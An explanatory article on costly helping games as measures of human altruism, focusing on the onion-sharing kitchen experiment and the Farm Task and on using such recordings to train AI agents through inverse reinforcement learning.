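# Costly helping games as a measure of human altruism and as training data for AI

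## What a costly helping game is and what it is meant to measure

In a costly helping game, a player can choose to help another player at a loss to their own score, pay, time or effort. Psychologists and economists treat the help players give as a measure of altruism, and some computer scientists now train artificial agents on recordings of the games.

In one costly helping game, from *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025), each player has 60 seconds to cook and deliver onion soup, at ten points a bowl. The player's onions are close to the stove, while a second cook in the kitchen next door has to walk farther for theirs. The player can leave an onion on a counter between the two kitchens for the second cook to take. Doing so doesn't deduct points, but it takes time the player could have spent filling their own pot, and may leave them with one less bowl of soup by the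 end of the round. This loss is an opportunity cost, meaning what the player could have earned with the time or resources spent on helping.

The measure depends on the two cooks having separate scores. In *Moment-to-moment decisions of when and how to help another person*, Osborn Popp and Gureckis distinguish collaborators, who work towards a common goal, from helpers, who put effort into somebody else's. If the cooks shared a score, passing an onion to the slower kitchen might just be good play, so it would not be evidence of generosity.

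### Altruistic behaviour and altruistic motive

The word "altruism" can refer to a behaviour or a motive. Altruistic behaviour benefits another at a cost to the actor, whatever the motive. An altruistic motive is wanting the other person to be better off for their own sake. Only the behaviour can be observed directly, and an altruistic motive is just one of its possible causes.

*Prosocial behavior and altruism* (Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann, 2022) describes an employee who compliments a superior in the hope of promotion. The compliment makes the superior feel good but takes almost no effort. Suppose the employee instead gives up a Saturday to help the superior move house, with the same hope. This act has a cost to the employee and a benefit to the superior, so it counts as altruistic behaviour, even though the employee need not care about the superior at all.

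Even if the employee expects to come out ahead, the lost Saturday can count as a cost rather than an investment, depending on the period over which one adds up gains and losses. Pfattheicher and colleagues explain that economists usually count costs and benefits within the situation at hand, while evolutionary biologists count them over a lifetime, in surviving offspring. Costly helping games use the economists' approach, counting the player's loss within the round but not what the player hopes to gain later.

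Philosophers put the difference in terms of desires. People have an instrumental desire because satisfying it will lead to something else they want, and an ultimate desire for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, the standard account is that people act altruistically only when an ultimate desire for someone else's well-being helps motivate them. The employee's wish to please the superior is instrumental, so it does not make the act altruistic.

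People can also have mixed motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* entry describes a driver who slows down near playing children both because she cares about them and because she fears punishment for reckless driving. So finding a selfish reason for helping does not show that there was no altruistic one. The entry also describes a man too ill to use his theatre ticket who rings the box office so that someone else can have the seat. He acts purely for another's benefit, but a costly helping game would not detect his altruism because he gives up nothing.

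So altruistic behaviour and altruistic motives can occur together, but either can occur without the other. The distinction matters because readers don't always keep the two apart. Schefczyk and Peacock (2010), in *Altruism as a Thick Concept*, argue that a psychological definition fits everyday use of the word better than a behavioural one. A researcher who reports that one group of players was "more altruistic" may mean only that they gave away more onions, but many readers will take it to mean that they cared more.

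### Why the help has to cost something

People can say they are generous without giving anything up. A person who would keep every onion can tick the same box on a questionnaire as a person who would give half of them away, and may do so in good faith. The two will behave differently when being generous means giving up onions.

A price also lets researchers measure how much people give and how their giving changes as it becomes more expensive. *Altruism in Experiments* (Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund, 2007) reviews work in which James Andreoni and John Miller offered people a series of choices about sharing money with an anonymous stranger. They varied both the sum and the price of giving, so that handing over a dollar sometimes cost the giver less than a dollar and sometimes more. Most people's choices could be explained by a single stable ranking of outcomes. Men and women were equally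 altruistic on average, but men gave more when giving was cheap, and women gave more when each dollar handed over cost the giver a dollar or more. A survey question about generosity that didn't mention a price would be unlikely to detect this difference.

Requiring people to give something up in order to help rules out cheap talk, but it doesn't show why they help. Andreoni and colleagues say that experimenters can only rule out selfish explanations one by one and treat any giving that remains as possible altruism. One explanation that is especially hard to rule out is what they call warm glow, the satisfaction a person gets from the act of giving itself, apart from any concern for the recipient. They suspect that warm glow and altruism usually occur together.

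### The dictator game, and what a helping game adds

The simplest ancestor of these games is the dictator game, an experiment in which one person divides a sum of money with another, who has no say. If the dictator starts with *m* dollars and gives away *g*, the payoffs are:

- dictator: *m* − *g*
- recipient: *g*

Each dollar given costs exactly one dollar. A dictator who cares only about money sets *g* to zero.

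The dictator game came out of a puzzle about the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split and the responder may reject it, leaving both with nothing. Proposers tended to make fair offers, but nobody could tell whether they were being kind or were afraid of rejection. In 1994 Robert Forsythe and colleagues took away the responder's power to reject, so proposers no longer had a reason to fear it. As Andreoni and colleagues summarise the results, the most common single choice is to keep everything, yet a significant fraction of people give, and the average share is about 25 per cent. That average describes neither group well, because many people give nothing and those who do give must therefore hand over more than a quarter on average.

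Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator experiments remains a standard reference on the game. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, records a 2014 re-examination of it by Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann, who found Engel's results robust with an important exception. In some experiments, the dictator can take money from the other person as well as give it. Engel had reported that this option made no statistically significant difference, but Zhang and Ortmann found that it did. The quarter that people give away therefore depends on the choices the game offers, and it is risky to treat it as a fixed quantity of human altruism.

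The dictator game also leaves out much of what helping involves. The dictator makes one decision, about money the experimenter has just handed over, for the benefit of someone with no particular need. Outside the laboratory, a person has to notice that something is wrong, work out what would help and judge how long it will take. In an example from Osborn Popp and Gureckis, you might gladly give directions to a stranger who stops you in the street, but balk if they expect you to walk several miles with them.

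The Farm Task brings such judgements into an experiment. It is a video game for two strangers, paired online, who play a red farmer and a purple farmer collecting vegetables and carrying them to a barn. Each farmer's score is the number of vegetables of their own colour in the barn multiplied by the energy they have left, and walking uses up energy. Either farmer may pick up the other's vegetables but earns nothing for doing so. Suppose the red farmer is on course to finish with five red vegetables and 60 units of energy, for 300 points. A four-step detour to fetch a purple turnip, at one unit of energy a step, would reduce the score to 5 × 56, or 280, a loss of 20 points. A farmer with only two red vegetables would lose eight points by making the same detour.

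The Farm Task was incentivised, with participants earning a performance bonus of up to $5 on top of a base payment of $7.50. The instructions never suggested that one player might help the other, but many players did. Osborn Popp and Gureckis also checked that this help was costly to the giver and valuable to the receiver, as the definition of altruistic behaviour requires. In data from 628 participants, they estimated that players scored about 6 points less in games where they helped, and about 30 points more in games where their partner helped them.

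One weakness of the game is that selfish players also have a reason to help. If a favour costs 6 points and is worth 30, two players who trade favours both come out well ahead, so a shrewd egoist would help in order to get help back. Players were more likely to help when their partner had just helped them. Osborn Popp and Gureckis acknowledge that players may also have helped to finish the round sooner. Neither motive applies in a single anonymous dictator game, because the recipient can do nothing in return and there is no round to finish. The need, timing and effort are more realistic in a helping game, but the same act has more possible explanations.

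### Why people who train AI want such data

Developers who want an AI system to act on human values can ask people what they value. The Moral Machine experiment, for instance, collected explicit judgements about the ethics of self-driving cars. Oliveira and colleagues instead want an agent to pick up values as a child does, by watching the people around it. Behaviour may show values that people do not state, either because they have never put them into words or because it is too easy to give a flattering answer.

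Play may reveal something that an interview would miss, but the study by Oliveira and colleagues cannot show this, because it recorded what players did and did not examine their beliefs or intentions towards the other cook. Behaviour also reflects things other than values, such as skill. A kind player who struggles to deliver a single soup may give away no onions.

A training signal is the data or score that a learning system uses to adjust its behaviour. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation a number, which a learning agent tries to maximise over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes that rule. In an example from the University of Washington, where the kitchen study took place, a tennis robot receives a reward whenever it scores a point. With inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the robot instead watches professionals play, and the algorithm infers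 a reward function that would lead an agent to behave similarly. In the kitchen, the training signal is the recorded play. If people often carry onions to their neighbour when their own pot is waiting, the inferred function will tend to give a higher number to situations in which the neighbour has an onion.

Oliveira and colleagues' main reason for preferring IRL to plain imitation is that an agent with a reward function can still work out which of its options scores best after someone rearranges the kitchen, while an agent that only copied movements would fail. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis treat the general problem of inferring altruism from behaviour as one for IRL with several agents. They argue that without knowing people's preferences, one can only guess whether their behaviour is appropriate.

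IRL, though, recovers a summary of behaviour. If two players leave an onion on the counter at the same point in their games, one out of concern for the other cook and one out of boredom, their recordings are identical, and an algorithm will infer the same thing from both.

### Does the game measure altruism, and does the result carry over?

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after. For a costly helping game, it depends on what "altruism" means. If it means altruistic behaviour, the game needs little more than a real cost and a real benefit, and the Farm Task figures are roughly the evidence one would ask for. Those figures are very weak evidence of an altruistic motive, however. Pfattheicher and colleagues recommend that researchers base their measure of a concept on their definition of it, so anyone who defines helping by its intention has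 to measure intentions. Yet of the 273 articles on prosocial behaviour or altruism they examined, published in four psychology journals between 2010 and 2021, only 70 included a definition.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, settings and stakes. The worry about costly helping games is that a minute of play for points may have little to do with decisions that matter. Andreoni and colleagues consider altruism well established in the laboratory but list its significance outside it as an open question. In one field experiment they review, Uri Gneezy and John List hired students for a day's work in a library and unexpectedly paid some of them 167 per cent of the agreed wage. The better-paid students worked harder for the first 90 minutes, but after the lunch break there was no difference. That experiment concerned repaying generosity rather than helping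 a stranger, but it shows how a short measurement can mislead.

A game can do well on one kind of validity and badly on the other. Players might help out of politeness, without deep concern for the other cook. If the same politeness makes them helpful at work, the game would predict real helping without measuring that concern. But if an AI agent learns the wrong motive from the game, it may behave differently from the players in other settings. Suppose players give away onions mainly because they think a researcher is watching. A reward function built from onions, pots and positions in the kitchen has no term for an audience, so the agent would keep giving in private, where the players would stop.

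## A complete example: the onion-sharing kitchen game

Oliveira and colleagues carried the kitchen game through every stage, from designing a way for players to help to training AI agents on the recordings. They needed two groups of people who helped at different rates, so they could check whether agents trained on each group would differ in the same way. They predicted that Latino Americans would share more onions than White Americans, and that players who had just received help would then give more help.

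The prediction about the two groups came from earlier research on culture. Psychologists have tended to describe Latino Americans as more collectivist, putting group harmony and other people's welfare ahead of personal gain, and White Americans as more individualist, placing more emphasis on autonomy and achievement. Two of the researchers, Andrew Meltzoff and Rodolfo Cortes Barragan, had also studied sharing in young children. They found signs of altruism in children as young as 19 months, and especially high levels of sharing among children raised in Latino American culture, according to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Joseph, 2025).

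### The two kitchens

The game is a simplified version of Overcooked, a commercial video game in which players fill kitchen orders against the clock. Two cooks work in separate kitchens, one in a blue hat on the left of the screen and one in a green hat on the right, and neither can enter the other's kitchen. Each kitchen has a stove, bowls, a delivery point and an unlimited supply of onions. To make a soup, a cook puts three onions in the pot, picks up a bowl, fills it from the pot and carries it to the delivery point. Each delivery adds ten points to that cook's own score.

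The cook on the right has to walk farther for onions, which are in a far corner. The cook on the left can leave an onion on a green counter square between the kitchens. Oliveira and colleagues call this square the cooperation bridge. Both scores and the time remaining stay on the screen. According to the University of Washington, players could also see into the other kitchen, so the cook on the left could watch the other one walking farther.

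The unequal kitchens give the better-placed cook a reason to help, but they also make the help harder to interpret. Oliveira and colleagues say that the game involves fairness as well as altruism, because the favoured player gives something up to help someone in an unfair position. A player who dislikes unfairness might stop passing onions once the scores were level, while a player who cares about the other cook might carry on. Their behaviour would often look the same in a single minute of play.

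Descriptions of the game also differ on whether the cooks are rivals. Joseph says they compete for points, while San Diego State University's *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026) calls the game cooperative. Neither word quite fits, because the goal was to deliver as many soups as possible, and a cook gained nothing by finishing ahead of the other or by raising their combined total. Still, with both scores on the screen, some players may have treated the round as a race. Those players would have had an extra reason to keep their onions, since giving them away would speed up a rival as well as slow their own progress. Others may have thought of the two cooks as a team and shared onions for that reason.

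### Three rounds with a hidden bot

Each participant played three 60-second rounds. Participants did not know that the other cook was a bot (a computer-controlled character).

| Round | Participant's kitchen | What the bot did | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left (onions near) | Cooked on the right and called for help | Onions the participant gave, per soup delivered |
| 2 | Right (onions far) | Cooked on the left, and either shared onions or never did | Onions the participant took from the bridge, per soup delivered |
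| 3 | Left (onions near) | Cooked on the right and called for help | Onions the participant gave, per soup delivered |

In Rounds 1 and 3, the bot called for help every time it walked past the bridge empty-handed. The call was an exclamation mark that appeared on the bridge just before the bot set off for its own distant onions. A player could see several calls a minute, so some of the sharing may have been a response to the request rather than to the bot's difficulty.

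In Round 2, participants swapped sides and had the longer walk themselves. The researchers randomly paired half of them with a bot that left onions on the bridge for them, and the other half with a bot that worked only on its own score and never shared. Round 1 gives a baseline for each person, so Round 3 shows whether their behaviour changed after playing with a generous or a selfish partner.

Using bots gave the researchers more control than pairing people would have. In the Farm Task, each player's choices can affect the other's, so a pair may be generous because one person started helping and the other followed. In the kitchen game, everyone in the same condition played with a bot running the same program.

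The drawback is that nobody received any help. The other cook was a bot, which doesn't benefit from an onion, so the game measures only how willing people are to help someone they believe is a person. That is still informative if the participants were deceived, but one who suspected that the other cook was a program may have kept every onion without being selfish.

### Who took part, and on what terms

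Oliveira and colleagues recruited 300 adults living in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. They used "Latino" for anyone born in Latin America or with ancestors from there. Recruitment ran from 29 November 2021 to 10 September 2022 on three websites that pay people to do online tasks. Prolific supplied 203 participants, Positly 59 and Amazon's MTurk 38. The researchers preferred Prolific because it let them screen people more precisely, but institutional restrictions forced them to recruit the rest elsewhere. All three sites sent participants to the same web page, so the study was the same for everyone.

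Prolific participants received a flat $2 for about ten minutes. No participant's pay depended on how many soups they delivered, so a player who gave away an onion risked losing points but not money, whereas a detour in the Farm Task could cost a player money.

After giving consent, participants filled in a questionnaire about their education, political orientation and ethnic background, and then played the game. This order could matter, because people who have just stated their ethnicity may have it in mind when they start to play.

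Next came a three-step tutorial. Participants could continue only after showing that they could move around the kitchen, take ingredients to the stove and deliver a soup. The tutorial seems to have worked, since every participant delivered a soup or gave help at least once over the three rounds. Ninety per cent did so at least four times, and half did so more than ten times. It is therefore unlikely that many people failed to help because they could not work the controls. Some may still not have known how to use the bridge, since these figures count soups and gifts together and participants did not have to show that they could pass an onion.

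The researchers chose the number of participants with a power analysis, which estimates how many people a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. They estimated the effect size from their first 100 participants and aimed for a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. Those 100 people seem likely to be included in the final 300. If so, the researchers decided how much more data to collect after seeing a difference between the groups, which can slightly raise the risk of a false positive. The final difference was clear enough that this probably doesn't affect the conclusion.

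During play, the software saved snapshots of the board layout, both cooks' actions, the time and the scores. Oliveira and colleagues have published code and data for replicating their findings. Anyone rebuilding the experiment would want to look there for details such as the exact distances and the timing of the bot's moves.

The preprint, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, appeared in 2023, more than a year after recruitment ended, and the journal article followed in December 2025. The article's wording is more cautious. The preprint's subtitle refers to learning "human value systems", which became "altruistic cultural values" in the article, and the description of a universal moral code for AI changed from "difficult or even impossible" to "challenging". All the participants played before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so participants in a repeat of the experiment today might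 be quicker to suspect that the other cook was a machine.

### The difference between the two groups

In Round 1, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, or about one for every four soups. White participants shared 0.14, or about one for every seven. The researchers tested the difference with an analysis of variance, which produces a number, F, that compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. If the groups were the same, F would usually be around 1 or less, and it would reach the observed value of 11.81 less than once in a thousand times.

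However, individuals varied a great deal. The standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, was 0.28 for Latino participants and 0.21 for White participants, larger than the average in both groups. Since nobody can share fewer than zero onions, this suggests that many players gave away few or none while some gave away a lot.

The averages differ by about 0.4 standard deviations, and the F value implies that group membership accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in sharing. Whether a participant was Latino is therefore a poor predictor of how many onions they gave. San Diego State University reports that the researchers do not want culturally attuned AI to categorise individuals or reinforce stereotypes, and these figures are a good reason to share that concern.

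It is also unclear how much of the gap is due to culture. Ethnicity could not be randomly assigned, and the two groups differed in gender balance and politics. Oliveira and colleagues still found that Latino participants shared significantly more in a supplementary analysis that controlled for age, gender and political orientation. Those factors are therefore less likely to explain the gap, but others still could.

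Latino participants also tended to share more after Round 1, but the difference was statistically significant only in Round 1. Round 2 could not have provided a second test, because participants were then in the right-hand kitchen and the figures count the onions they collected. Round 3 could have, but half the players had just met a generous bot and half a selfish one, which would have added variation unrelated to ethnicity. The lack of a significant result in Round 3 does not show that the groups had become alike. But the evidence for a difference rests on one minute of play per person, the same minute the researchers used to train their agents.

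### The effect of receiving help

The evidence for the effect of receiving help is stronger, because the researchers decided at random who would get it. Sharing roughly doubled between Round 1 and Round 3 among participants whose bot had shared onions in Round 2 (F = 26.89, P < 0.0001), but hardly changed among those whose bot had kept everything (F = 0.61, P = 0.44). The doubling was from a low level, and Oliveira and colleagues put the difference between Rounds 1 and 3 at 0.28 standard deviations, which researchers would usually call a small effect.

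The participants with the selfish bot help rule out other explanations. They had as much practice as the others, so practice alone cannot explain why only the others became more generous. They also spent Round 2 in the harder kitchen, walking back and forth for onions for a minute without help. If this made them more sympathetic to the next cook who had to do it, they did not share more as a result.

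The article tests each half of the participants separately but does not compare the two changes directly. A significant change in one half and a non-significant change in the other do not by themselves prove that the changes differ. With F values as far apart as 26.89 and 0.61, a direct comparison would very probably confirm the difference.

It is harder to say what the helpful bot changed in people. They may have wanted to repay a favour, or taken the bot's behaviour as a sign of how they ought to play. Some of them may also not have understood the bridge until they saw an onion appear on it. In that case, they may have been just as willing to help before but not known how.

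In the supplementary analysis, Oliveira and colleagues also report that in Round 3, among participants who had received help, those with left-leaning political views shared more than those in the centre. They found no such pattern among participants who had received none. They treat this as a lead for future work because they calculate that a reliable test would need 205 people in each political group. They had 141 on the left, 101 in the centre and 58 on the right, and only about half of each group had met the helpful bot.

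### The limits the researchers acknowledge

Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that little was at stake. Helping took time and perhaps meant delivering fewer soups, but neither sharing nor refusing to share earned a player any money. They think the low stakes may have exaggerated the difference between the two groups, and they suggest repeating the experiment with pay that depends on the number of soups delivered. The result is hard to predict, because the difference would shrink if both groups became equally careful with their onions but grow if pay discouraged sharing more among White participants than among Latino participants.

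They also point out that the game offered a single, clear way to be altruistic, which was to give the other cook an onion. Many real decisions about helping have no obviously right answer, and people may disagree about what counts as help. The study covered only two cultural groups and one kind of behaviour, so a difference in onion sharing does not establish that one group is more altruistic in general. The researchers warn that results from such a simple game may not carry over to complicated real-world situations.

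The last of their limits on the human data is that they did not measure participants' beliefs and intentions. Joseph is mistaken in describing the data as coming from people "making explicit value judgments", because nobody asked the players to judge anything. At the end of Round 3, the researchers could easily have asked participants whether they thought the other cook was a person, whether they had noticed the calls for help, and why they had shared or kept their onions. People do not always know their own reasons, but the answers would at least have identified those who suspected a bot or had not understood the bridge.

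Anyone designing a costly helping game has to make the same choices that Oliveira and colleagues made. They have to decide what a player loses by helping, and whether that includes money. They also have to decide whether the other player can ask for help or return it, since both give people reasons to help that have little to do with altruism. Then they need a way to score the play. Dividing onions shared by soups delivered is one way, but the score is undefined for a player who delivers no soup. If the aim is to train an agent, the designer must also choose which stretches of play it will learn from, and what would count as evidence that it had learned to be generous rather than just to put onions on a green square.

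## Set the cost of helping

Researchers designing a costly helping game choose what a player gives up by helping, how much of it, and how easily the player can see this in advance. Players of the kitchen game give up time, and only indirectly points. Suppose a player is on course to deliver a last soup with five seconds to spare. They lose nothing by making a four-second trip to the bridge, but a six-second trip loses them the soup, which is worth ten points. Few players could work this out in the middle of a round. The researchers' measure, onions given per soup delivered, also counts an onion the same whether or not giving it lost the player points.

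Other experiments use money, physical effort or pain, and several of them set an exact price for each act of help.

### Effort and pain

Much everyday help takes effort, which researchers can measure with a device that records how hard someone squeezes it. In *Aging Increases Prosocial Motivation for Effort*, Lockwood, Abdurahman and colleagues (2021) gave 95 younger adults and 92 older adults repeated choices about whether to squeeze. Each squeeze required 30 to 70 per cent of the participant's maximum strength and earned 2 to 10 credits for either the participant or another person. *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour* used the same task. Participants could instead rest for one credit, and the researchers converted the credits into money at the end.

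Younger adults were less willing to make the harder squeezes for someone else than for themselves, and when they did agree to work for the other person, they squeezed less hard. Older adults were more willing to work for others. A game that recorded only whether people agreed to help would have missed the weaker squeezes, so it is worth measuring both the effort a player agrees to and the effort they then make.

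A designer could borrow two other features of the task. The researchers set each level as a percentage of the participant's own strength, so weak and strong people have to make roughly the same effort relative to their ability. Participants also make the same choices for their own benefit, which lets the researchers separate selfishness from a dislike of squeezing, since someone who refuses to work at 70 per cent for a stranger may also refuse to do it for themselves.

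Matthew Apps, one of the researchers behind an earlier study with this task, says in the University of Oxford's *Helping others can be too much effort* that people are very willing to spare others physical harm, less willing to give up money for them, and "rather apathetic" about effort. This comparison mixes what the helper gives up with what the other person gets, so it doesn't show that people are generous until helping becomes tiring.

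*Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior* (Massaccesi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept the effort but changed the benefit to fewer electric shocks. Its 50 participants each made 150 choices between leaving the number of shocks at six and squeezing the device to reduce it to between one and five. Half the choices concerned shocks to the participant's own hand, and half shocks to a stranger. The researchers found no credible evidence that people were less willing to work for the stranger than for themselves, or that they squeezed less hard. The stranger was in fact working with the researchers and received no shocks.

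How much effort people will make for others depends on what the effort achieves. In the kitchen game, giving the other cook an onion saves them a walk and supplies a third of a ten-point soup. A player who doesn't give one may be indifferent to the other cook, or may just think a third of a virtual soup is worth little to anyone.

Pain can also be the cost of helping. Massaccesi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people behaved selfishly when they had to suffer pain to earn money for someone else. Mental effort is a less obvious cost. According to *Cognitive effort for self, strangers, and charities*, people in laboratories will even endure physical pain to avoid mental effort. Keeping an eye on the kitchen next door takes some mental effort, so a designer who counts only seconds and points will underestimate the cost of helping.

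### Real and imagined costs

People often say they would pay a price that they would not pay in reality. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people a real £20 each and 20 chances to spend up to £1 of it on protecting someone else from an electric shock. The more they spent, the weaker the shock, and the full £1 prevented it. They had met the other person and felt a mild sample shock themselves. After each decision, they watched a recording of the person's hand that they believed was live video. Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do.

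The people with real money kept an average of £12.52, and every one kept something. Those who read the description said they would keep an average of £1.53, and only 7 per cent said they would keep any. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74 per cent wrongly expected participants to keep less money when the shocks and the money were real.

The real price was also higher than the amount spent, because at the end participants could press a button that multiplied their remaining money by a random number between one and ten. If all ten numbers were equally likely, each £1 spent on preventing a shock reduced the final payout by £5.50 on average. Participants knew about the multiplier but not which number would come up, so they were deciding whether to give up a gamble as well as some cash.

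FeldmanHall and colleagues then made the imaginary version gradually more realistic:

- a longer written description
- a computer version in which people worked through all 20 decisions
- a "near-real" version in which they also met the other person and felt the sample shock, but the money and the shocks were still imaginary

People kept more at each step. In the near-real version, the amount they kept did not differ significantly from the amount kept by people with real money.

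This is encouraging for flat-rate games like the kitchen game, because it suggests that going through a situation can make people behave much as they would with money at stake. However, the near-real group had only 15 people. If their choices varied about as much as those of people with real money, the study could easily have missed a difference of £3 in either direction. The kitchen players also never met the other cook, which makes their game more like the plain computer version, where people gave up more than in the near-real one.

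Real money has a smaller effect in dictator games, where nobody gets hurt. In *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2024) asked 1,195 people to split £1 with another participant. They randomly assigned each person to real payment, a one-in-ten chance of payment, or no payment. The later journal article, *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), reports that hypothetical choices clustered more tightly around an equal split than paid ones, although the researchers had expected real money to make choices more alike. The same thing happened when 308 people played for £5.

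That clustering could make it harder to use a game to tell people apart, because a generous person and a selfish one may both choose an equal split if it is the polite answer and costs nothing. It could also make the same difference between two groups' averages look larger, because researchers often divide that difference by the spread of the scores.

### Stakes, prices and earned money

The price of helping is what the helper loses for each unit the other person gains. Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten raises the stakes but doesn't change the price.

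Andreoni and Miller varied the price itself in their experiment on sharing money with a stranger. If a person starts with *m* dollars and each dollar the stranger receives costs them *p*, the possible outcomes satisfy:

own payoff + *p* × stranger's payoff = *m*

Varying *p* helps separate people who are generous in different ways. Suppose two people each have $10 and are each paired with a stranger. The first wants both players to end up with the same amount, and the second wants the combined total to be as large as possible. At a price of 50 cents, the first gives up $3.33, leaving each player with $6.67, while the second gives up all $10 so that the stranger gets $20. At a price of $2, the first gives up $6.67, leaving each player with $3.33, and the second gives nothing. A researcher who tested only the lower price would call the second person more altruistic, and one who tested only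 the higher price would conclude the opposite.

Stakes seem to matter less than one might expect. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 18 comparisons of smaller and larger real stakes in dictator games. People gave a slightly smaller share when more money was involved. The difference was about 0.14 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.27. But the larger stake was typically only $20, and the effect tended to be bigger in experiments with a wider gap between the stakes. Their fitted line was:

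effect = −0.048 + 0.243 × log₁₀(larger stake ÷ smaller stake)

A line fitted to 18 scattered points predicts an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations when stakes rise tenfold and 0.44 when they rise a hundredfold. These predictions are weakly supported, especially at the upper end. The two comparisons with a hundredfold gap came from the same Bangladeshi study, where the larger stake was about 100 days' pay. Their effects were 1.10 when people could give money and −0.10 when they could take it.

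In *High Incentives without High Cost*, Hopp tested a tenfold increase in stakes on 708 people in Germany with monthly household incomes below €2,000. Dictators divided either €10 or €100, displayed as either 10 or 100 points, and gave about 40 per cent in all four combinations. The estimated effect of the larger stake was so close to zero that a true effect of even 0.2 standard deviations is unlikely. The number of points made no clear difference either, so a designer probably can't make a small sum feel large by displaying it as more points.

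People who give a constant share still give much more money when the stakes are higher. Forty per cent is €4 of €10 but €40 of €100. In Hopp's study, 42 per cent of dictators split the money exactly in half, which suggests that many were applying a rule about fair shares. A helping game offers no such rule, because a walk to the bridge has no obvious fair share. The finding that stakes barely matter when people divide money may therefore not apply to helping.

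Giving also depends on where the money came from. Larney and colleagues note that dictators give less when they have earned the money, citing experiments by Todd Cherry and others. They excluded earned money from their own analysis because people may feel entitled to it, which would obscure the effect of the amount. People also seem to respect other people's earnings. *Taking games*, a meta-analysis of experiments in which players can take another person's money, found that players take less when the other person has earned it.

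In most dictator games, the experimenter gives players the money. Players in a helping game earn their points by cooking soup or collecting vegetables, and may feel they deserve to keep them. So if the same people give away 25 per cent of a windfall but only 5 per cent of their cooking time, the difference doesn't show that they are less altruistic when they cook. A designer could test whether earning points makes players give less by giving some players free points at the start and making others earn the same number.

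### Pricing a detour in the Farm Task

In the Farm Task, researchers can calculate the cost of a particular act of help. Each of the 314 pairs played 12 games, with the vegetables in a different arrangement each time. Players took turns clicking on a vegetable, the barn or a button to pass. If a player chose a vegetable or the barn, the farmer walked there by the shortest route, so clumsiness with the controls did not add to the cost.

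Each farmer started with 100 units of energy. Walking one tile used one unit in the low-cost condition and two in the high-cost condition. Since the score is own vegetables multiplied by remaining energy, the cost of a detour is:

points lost = extra tiles × energy per tile × own vegetables delivered

For a farmer who delivers six of their own vegetables, a five-tile detour lowers their score by 5 × 2 × 6 = 60 points in the high-cost condition and by 30 in the low-cost condition. Players can see the distance and their own energy before deciding, but they may not know how many of their own vegetables will reach the barn, so they can only estimate how many points they would lose.

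Before collecting data, Osborn Popp and Gureckis registered their predictions that players would help more when walking used less energy, when they could see their partner's score and energy, and when they could carry more than their partner. In some pairs, both players could carry four vegetables, while in others one could carry five and the other three. The planned tests supported only the prediction about backpacks. That test assumed that the amount of help followed a bell curve, which it did not, so the researchers also fitted regression models with looser assumptions. In those models too, players with larger backpacks were more likely to help.

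The backpack result can be read as a response to the cost of helping. A turnip picked up for a partner fills a backpack slot until the player next visits the barn. That may mean an extra trip for a player with three slots, while a player with five may have room to spare.

More surprisingly, doubling the cost of walking had no detectable effect. Osborn Popp and Gureckis say that costs may still matter, because their comparison between pairs couldn't detect an effect. Under the game's rules, the cost doubled for both players, which may also explain the result. Suppose a five-tile detour by the red farmer saves the purple farmer 12 tiles, and both deliver six vegetables. In the low-cost condition, red loses 30 points and purple gains 72. In the high-cost condition, red loses 60 and purple gains 144. In both conditions, red loses about 42 points for every 100 that purple gains. To change that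 ratio, the designer would have to raise the cost of walking for only one farmer.

Players in the Farm Task can sometimes help without losing points. A farmer's energy cannot fall below zero, and a farmer who reaches zero can keep walking but earns nothing in that game. Researchers should therefore exclude help given at zero energy from a measure of costly help. Farmers use energy twice as fast in the high-cost condition, so such help may have been more common there. That would tend to hide any reluctance to help among players who still had points to lose.

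Passing creates a similar problem. A player who passes, or fails to choose within ten seconds, loses five units of energy. Suppose the red farmer has already delivered all six red vegetables, but the game continues because purple turnips are still in the field. In the low-cost condition, Red loses 30 points by passing but only 18 by walking three tiles to a turnip. Red will also have to carry the turnip to the barn, but this may end the game sooner and avoid further passes. A player who cared only about their own score might well help.

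### How players responded to the price

Players did help less when an individual act took more effort. For each turn, Osborn Popp and Gureckis measured the distance to the partner's nearest vegetable, and each one-unit increase cut the odds of helping (the chance of helping divided by the chance of not helping) by more than half. Players also helped more when they had more energy left and when red and purple vegetables grew close together. They helped much less when each patch contained a single colour.

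Distance is only a rough guide to how much extra energy helping takes, however, because that depends on what the player would otherwise have done. If a turnip is three tiles away but on the path to a tomato the red farmer was going to collect anyway, picking it up may take almost no extra energy. If it is three tiles in the other direction, red has to walk there and back.

This may explain why players seemed to give up so little to help. In games where they helped, they lost an average of 5.91 points, about a tenth of the loss from the 60-point detour. For a farmer with six vegetables, 5.91 points is roughly one unit of energy. Players apparently helped when they would lose few points and ignored most opportunities that would lose them many. Since the partner gained 30.48 points, even a mildly generous person might have helped in many of these cases.

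Osborn Popp and Gureckis also simulated pairs of farmers that always went to the nearest vegetable, whatever its colour. These farmers often "helped" each other only because the nearest vegetable was the wrong colour. But they didn't tend to return help on the next turn as the human players did, so the human players were not just collecting whatever was closest. Some apparent help in the recordings could still be players choosing a vegetable because it was convenient.

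### Checking that help was costly

Comparing scores from games with and without help, as Osborn Popp and Gureckis did, is a sensible start, but it may underestimate the cost of helping. Players choose when to help, and they may choose games that are already going well. Helpers would then have scored more than non-helpers even without helping. The researchers adjusted for features such as the number of vegetables, but they could not adjust for everything a player noticed.

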